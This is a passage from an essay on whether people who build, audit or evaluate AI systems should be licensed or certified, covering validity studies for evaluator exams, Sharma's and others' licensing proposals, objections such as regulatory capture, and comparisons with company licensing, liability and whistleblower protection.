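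Publications are losing value as evidence too. The computer scientist Lemire (2026) wrote in *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* that someone who is not a high-level mathematician can now use AI to produce the equivalent of a good doctoral thesis in mathematics in a few weeks. MATS found that publications were the most consistent signal in its applications, but they may not remain so if applicants can produce papers without understanding them.

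In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) describes how AI is making it harder to judge job candidates in theoretical computer science. AI makes papers easier to write, so there will be more of them. Hiring committees cannot easily tell what an author contributed, and may reward people who can afford the more expensive models. Authors often disclose how they used AI, but Fortnow expects them to word these statements carefully, or even misleadingly, once committees judge candidates by them. Recommendation letters are also less useful as evidence, because AI now seems to write many of them.

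Fortnow says young researchers were already splitting their work into as many papers as conferences would accept, because departments counted papers. A group of theory faculty now recommends that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also recommends testing more thoroughly whether candidates understand their work, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a board. Huiberts says in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main German and Dutch research funders already judge people on a few chosen papers, as does Britain's national evaluation of universities.

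An AI safety employer could adopt the same practice by asking every candidate the same questions about her best paper: why she chose that test, what else could explain the result, and which experiment failed. This would be a structured interview, the method with the highest average validity. It would take more of senior researchers' time, which is already scarce. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their own research, although he suspects that departments would feel queasy about it. Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes* (2026) suggests that AI may be good at finding the right applicants because it stays consistent across many conversations. That is plausible, since structured interviews differ from unstructured ones largely in their consistency and have more than twice the validity.

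Lovén also asks what a licence should certify when AI does part of the licensed work. A patient still needs a licensed doctor to prescribe a drug, even if the diagnosis came from a model. He raises the possibility of a narrower credential for a particular way of working with AI, much as pilots need a separate rating for certain types of aircraft. Another possibility is to make the person who signs AI-produced work strictly liable for it. This would give an auditor a strong reason to check the model's output, though it would not measure anyone's skill.

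### What a validity study for AI safety would need

To test whether a credential predicts good AI safety work, people in the field first have to agree on what good work is. Most hiring studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employees correlate at only about 0.6, and many studies do not record what the supervisors thought they were rating. Agreement might well be lower in AI safety because its researchers disagree about which lines of research are worth pursuing.

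American military researchers found a more direct measure in the 1980s. Sackett and colleagues describe how soldiers carried out set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer marked each step on a checklist. For AI evaluators, the equivalent would be to give everyone the same ten models, six with planted faults and four without, and count both the faults they found and their false alarms. Without the four sound models, a candidate could get full marks by reporting a fault in every model. Researchers would also have to check that the planted faults resemble those that arise on their own, perhaps by adding a few real faults that other teams had found earlier.

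A test like this measures what people can do when they know someone is watching. Psychologists distinguish this from typical performance, which also depends on how hard people try over months of ordinary work. An auditor might find all six faults in the test but later soften a report because she wants the client to hire her again. To measure that, a reviewer would have to re-examine a sample of her real audits using the same records.

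The number of participants is a smaller obstacle. A study of about 47 people would have a good chance of detecting an exam validity of 0.40, and about 194 people would be enough to detect a validity of 0.20. Because all participants face the same faults, the study needs far fewer people than the thousands of real audits a researcher would need to compare failure rates. The fellowships that expected to train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 could supply the participants. Testing whether adding a degree improves on an exam's predictions would take more people.

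A study of whether an exam predicts performance would have to include people who failed it and people who have no degree. If the researchers studied only those who passed, range restriction could make a useful exam look worthless. Including the others would be safe, since nobody has to rely on the participants' findings. The markers should not know anyone's exam score or employer. The researchers should repeat the study after a year with newer models, because skill at testing one generation of AI may not carry over to the next.

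Each kind of AI safety work would need its own measure of performance. Counting how many planted faults a person finds makes sense for evaluators and for auditors who judge the quality of tests, but it would be no use for policy advisers and not much use for people trying to invent better training methods. For research, a panel could read anonymous reports several years later and judge which ones had turned out to be right and useful, but by then the exam under study might be out of date.

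The organisations that sell certificates could most easily test whether candidates' scores predict performance, because they already hold the scores, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. As a safeguard, an outside group could publish its measure of good work and its method of analysis before seeing any scores, and the issuer could agree beforehand to let the group publish whatever it finds.

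## Proposals to license AI engineers, and the objections

Most of the credentials discussed so far are for people who check AI systems. Some lawyers and AI researchers want to license the people who build them, partly to keep out incompetent engineers and partly to help competent ones refuse bad orders. *Licensing AI Engineers*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, points out that people have argued about licensing software engineers for decades.

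### Sharma's proposal

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, makes the most detailed case for licensing AI engineers in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025). One of her examples comes from the covid pandemic, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing patients and predicting how the disease would progress. Researchers who reviewed 62 of these models found none fit for clinical use, yet hospitals were already using such tools on patients. Sharma blames basic errors in training and testing, and the decision to sell unfinished products to desperate hospitals. She wants such errors to count as malpractice.

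Under her plan, the federal government would create a licensing board, and anyone who builds AI products for sale would need a licence. University researchers and open-source contributors would be exempt because they do not offer a service to the public. The board would decide harder cases, such as whether people who compile training data or test finished models are AI engineers. Later it could add lower grades of licence, much as states license nurse practitioners to do some of a doctor's work.

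Applicants would have to complete standardised training and show they are competent. Sharma wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics, which few do now. The board and professional associations would then write detailed technical and ethical standards. She would model these on the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, for which thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public criticism.

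A colleague or a member of the public could report an engineer who, for example, had not checked training data for bias. A tribunal would investigate and could fine her, order more training, or suspend or revoke her licence. People harmed by her work could also sue. The court would judge her by "customary care", meaning what competent engineers do, and not by the jury's own idea of what was reasonable. An engineer who followed a respected minority view would not be liable.

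Sharma also wants whoever gives final approval to a product to be responsible for all of it. She cites the 1981 collapse of a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. One engineer argued that each designer was responsible only for his own part. The civil engineers' society disagreed and held the engineer whose seal approved the design responsible for the whole structure.

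Sharma argues that these rules would help engineers refuse their employers' demands. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would make her care negligent. Similarly, if the profession prohibited open-sourcing highly capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to do it. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, says a licensed engineer would hold the "trump card on development decisions". She expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give them a financial reason not to ask for negligent work.

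### Mittelstadt and the social dilemma

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt had suggested a narrower scheme, which would start by licensing developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police. He counted at least 84 initiatives that had published principles for AI ethics and doubted that they would achieve much. He argued that AI developers, unlike doctors, had no shared aim comparable to the patient's health, no duty to pursue one, no long professional history, no tested ways of turning principles into practice, and no boards that could bar them from practising.

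Studies of ethical codes support his doubts. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional developers considered ethical dilemmas in software. The researchers found no evidence that the ACM's code of ethics influenced the participants' decisions. Mittelstadt cites a review of many studies, which found that codes reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. A licensing board could enforce a code, but it would have much less influence over a company's culture.

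Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, explain why a well-meaning engineer may build a harmful system. Their example is a developer who discovers that her company's hiring tool discriminates against minorities, and that fixing the bias would make the tool perform worse. If she complains, the company may ignore her or threaten to replace her. They call this a social dilemma because society would be better off if every developer refused to build such a tool, but each one risks so much by refusing that she goes along with it.

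Strümke and colleagues propose a compulsory licence for everyone who develops medium- or high-risk AI. A company would then gain little by replacing a developer who refused to do unethical work, because her replacement would have to follow the same code. Companies face a similar dilemma, since one that behaves well may lose business to less ethical competitors. The researchers think licensing would solve this too, because no company could find developers willing to do the unethical work, but they acknowledge that they cannot be sure it would have this effect.

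### Whether a licence would protect refusal

An engineer's refusal to sign offers protection only if nearly all the other qualified engineers refuse too. Suppose a company needs a licensed engineer's signature to release a model, and ten of its staff are qualified to sign. If each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all ten will refuse only 35% of the time, and the company will get its signature the rest of the time. If each has a 99% chance, all ten will refuse 90% of the time. Real engineers would talk to one another, and fear for their licences might make them all refuse together.

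Engineers might well all agree to refuse a demand to falsify test results, but they are less likely to agree on whether a week of testing is enough. In such disputes, Sharma's standard of customary care works against her purpose. It protects an engineer who holds a respected minority view, so a company can look for one whose view permits the release. A specific rule, such as a list of tests that every model must undergo before release, would prevent this, but the profession would have to agree on the list.

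The small number of employers can also limit how much a licence helps an engineer. If she leaves a frontier developer, she keeps her licence but loses access to the model that worried her, and the few other companies that could hire her may want her to do the same work. Sharma hopes licensed engineers will start competing firms. But she also cites estimates that training a system costs $4 million and could cost up to $500 million in less than ten years, and a licence would not provide that money.

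*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which describes teaching mathematics students about such conflicts, points out that a threat of dismissal works best on people with a mortgage or a family. Others leave because they can easily find another job. Jacob Coxon could afford to resign from Anthropic, but resigning did not give him a veto over what the company built. A licence could do more for an engineer with a mortgage, provided the law also entitled her to compensation or reinstatement if the company dismissed her for following the code.

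Anecdotal evidence suggests that licences affect behaviour. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2025) quotes Sarah Matin, a water quality manager, as saying, "I always think about my license when I make decisions." But she is one engineer, quoted by a society that favours licensing, and she does not describe refusing an employer's order. A licence would probably help most when an order plainly breaks a rule, and less when people disagree about the risk, as they often do in frontier AI.

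### Unsettled knowledge and varied work

Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, doubts that AI developers should count as professionals yet. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he argues that the law should treat an occupation as a profession when its work depends on subjective judgement, often turns out badly despite that judgement, and meets a vital need. He thinks software developers qualify, but that society did not yet depend on AI in the same way and that experts might come to agree on much of how to build it. AI developers exercise most of their judgement early, when they choose a learning method, its settings and the data, and they often reuse other people's choices.

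Sharma replies that professionalization can improve an immature field because it forces practitioners to develop standards. They could begin by banning the worst practices. She says standards already exist for some things, such as basic statistics, tests for bias and red-teaming. Her answer is good for products like the covid tools, whose developers had ignored known methods. It is weaker for frontier models, because evaluators have no agreed way to detect deception. ChatGPT has been available for only four years, while the psychiatrists' manual took six to produce.

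Another objection is that AI developers do too many different things for one licence to cover. They come from many disciplines, and some already belong to another profession. Strümke and colleagues quote a description of the problem as "a perfect definitional storm", but say that companies will keep avoiding responsibility until someone defines who is an AI developer. Sharma would let the board set the definition and revise it as the work changes.

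In the Law Gazette, the barrister Jacob Turner and the policy specialist Tristan Goodman propose copying British financial regulation, which covers people by what they do rather than by job title. They would cover anyone who "develops AI systems in the course of business", including paid staff at a non-profit. This definition is simple, but it would include a hospital analyst who builds a small model to predict bed numbers. Mittelstadt's plan to start with high-risk systems avoids that problem but is hard to apply to general-purpose models, because their developers may not know whether a customer will use them to write adverts or to sort patients.

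### Blame and control of the board

Licensing individuals can also shift attention away from the companies that employ them. Mittelstadt, who supports licensing, raises this objection to codes of ethics. He argues that focusing on unethical individuals distracts from unethical organisations and business models, and that faults in an AI system can rarely be traced to one person. For example, an engineer might lose her licence over a rushed release, while the executive who set the deadline needed no licence and kept his job.

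Sharma proposes making one person clearly responsible and giving that person the power to say no. She argues that executives may set the budget but lack the expertise to decide what is technically safe. NSPE's *AI Advances* describes a similar proposal, under which a licensed engineer or certified person could approve or reject an AI project. Holding that person responsible is fair only if they have enough time and access to check the work. If the company gives them two days to approve a model that hundreds of people built, they mainly serve as someone to blame.

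The board could fall under the control of the people it regulates. In a Fordham University interview, *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*, Sharma calls this the biggest criticism of her proposal. Established engineers can raise entry requirements to reduce competition, and they may be reluctant to punish colleagues. In her article, Sharma acknowledges that some American licensing rules are hard to defend. Cosmetologists, for example, need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians.

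To guard against this, she suggests that at least half the board's members should not be practising AI engineers. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards, and the government would have to fund the work properly. These measures would help, but few people understand frontier models and have no ties to a developer. Board members might also hope to work for a developer after leaving the board. Strümke and colleagues warn that large companies could sponsor the associations that write ethical codes and so influence the codes.

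Other professions may want control too. NSPE's position statement says people who build or oversee AI that directly affects public safety should meet engineering licensure standards. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that BCS's deputy president also called for the industry to professionalise in September 2026. Both bodies have experience of professional standards and would gain members or influence if governments agreed.

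### Work abroad and work done by AI

Critics also warn that licensing would slow innovation or drive the work to countries that don't require it. Sharma replies that licensing would restrict commerce but leave research open to everyone, and she is happy for fewer bad products to reach the market. Turner and Goodman compare AI with Britain's law and accountancy firms, which sell their services abroad partly because clients trust regulated professionals. The comparison is plausible for a bank buying a credit model, but less so for a customer who just wants the most capable chatbot.

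A country could require a licensed engineer to approve every AI product sold there, wherever the developer built it. A company would then gain little by moving its engineers abroad. But the rule would not cover models that a foreign company used only internally, or that people could download from a foreign website.

A newer objection is that AI systems now do much of the engineering themselves. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that engineers are moving from writing code to overseeing it and remain responsible for the result, including security flaws in code that AI wrote. Bellack (2026), in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification*, expects that as AI eliminates the traditional junior engineering job, training will come to resemble that of licensed professions. On this view, AI strengthens the case for a licence because a few people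 will be responsible for far more work.

Licensed engineers would have to be able to check the AI's work. If AI agents produced 400 changes to a program in a day and each took five minutes to review, an engineer would need about 33 hours to review them all. Lovén suggests that regulators might certify the whole workflow, including how people audit the AI's output. AI also weakens the social-dilemma argument, which assumes that if a developer refuses to do the work, the employer must find another developer. If an AI agent can finish the work, the developer's refusal matters only where the law requires a human signature.

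### Licensing people compared with other rules

Several current proposals would license companies or their products. New York's bill A. 3356 would require developers and deployers of high-risk AI to get a state licence before they deploy or significantly change a system (Propelus, *Government Relations Update May 2026*, 2026). In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged the UN Security Council to have frontier AI licensed like nuclear power (Stanciuc, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, 2026). Governments can license people too. Sharma notes that the United States licenses the people who operate nuclear reactors as well as the plants.

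A company licence can be permissive. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group. The bill would let companies provide medical care through AI with no person supervising each case, and no individual would risk their livelihood over a wrong diagnosis. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement.

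Liability applies after harm has happened. For the near term, Choi prefers strict liability, under which the liable party pays for harm even if it was careful. If every company tests its models for a week when a month is needed, an engineer who tests for a week meets the standard of customary care. Strict liability would still make the company pay for the harm, which gives it a reason to do better than the rest of the industry.

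| Measure | Failure it addresses best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| License engineers | Unqualified or careless work, and orders that clearly break a technical standard | Executives' decisions, and standards that are too low |
| License companies | Weak security and internal controls, and managers who ignore warnings | The cost favours large companies |
| Approve models | A dangerous model that tests can identify before release | Accidents during training or internal use, and faults the tests miss |
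| Impose liability | Saving money on safety at other people's expense | Damage too great for the company to pay for, and harm that victims cannot trace |
| Protect whistleblowers | Dangers the company knows about and hides | Dangers nobody inside has noticed |

In the earlier example of the hacking tests, if a manager told an evaluator to report the score of 6 out of 20 and omit the 13, a licence would give her grounds to refuse. Whistleblower protection would let her tell a regulator without losing her job, and an inspector enforcing a company licence might find the missing result in the records. A regulator responsible for approving models could rerun the tasks.

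But if everyone was honest and the tasks were too easy, the evaluator would have nothing to refuse or report. A licence would help only if she had learned to recognise a weak test. A regulator with harder tasks would be more likely to discover the problem, and liability would give the company a reason to look for it. For frontier models, licensing engineers therefore looks more useful as an addition to rules for companies and models than as a replacement. Strümke and colleagues, Mittelstadt, and Turner and Goodman all want other regulation as well, and Sharma says licensing works alongside it.

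### Model builders and safety researchers

The case for licensing is stronger for people who build and release models than for people who study their dangers. A bad model can harm millions of people who never chose to use it. If an independent researcher wrongly reports that a model is dangerous, the developer may lose some business, but other researchers can check the claim. Preventing anyone from investigating a true warning could do much more harm.

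Suppose 100 independent researchers examine a model, and each has a 2% chance of finding a hidden fault. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 87%. If a licensing rule cuts their number to 30, that chance falls to 45%. Even if each licensed researcher had a 4% chance, the group's chance would be only 71%. Researchers who all search in the same places would have a lower chance than these figures, which is another reason to let in people with unusual training.

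Sharma's exemption for research would protect many of these critics, but her board could decide that testing models counts as engineering. A small non-profit that sells evaluations might then need licensed staff. Turner and Goodman's definition could cover a salaried safety researcher who trains a model to deceive in order to learn how to detect deception. In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives released a draft bill that would require independent verification organisations to be licensed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026). Licensing those who issue official verdicts is easier to justify than licensing everyone who looks for faults.

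A licensing board could also discipline researchers for warning about AI risks. Sharma mentions doctors who lost their licences for spreading misinformation about covid vaccines. The evidence on those vaccines was strong, but AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A developer embarrassed by a licensed researcher's report could file a complaint against her, and board members from the industry might sincerely consider her alarmist. Protection for respected minority views would help her, but she might still spend months defending her licence.

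A licence makes more sense for safety researchers who have power over a release. Someone who signs a developer's final safety assessment is in much the same position as the engineer who approves a bridge. Other safety work, such as testing whether a model can help make a pathogen, is dangerous in itself. A government can control access to the hazardous material and to unreleased models while leaving anyone free to look for faults in models already on sale.
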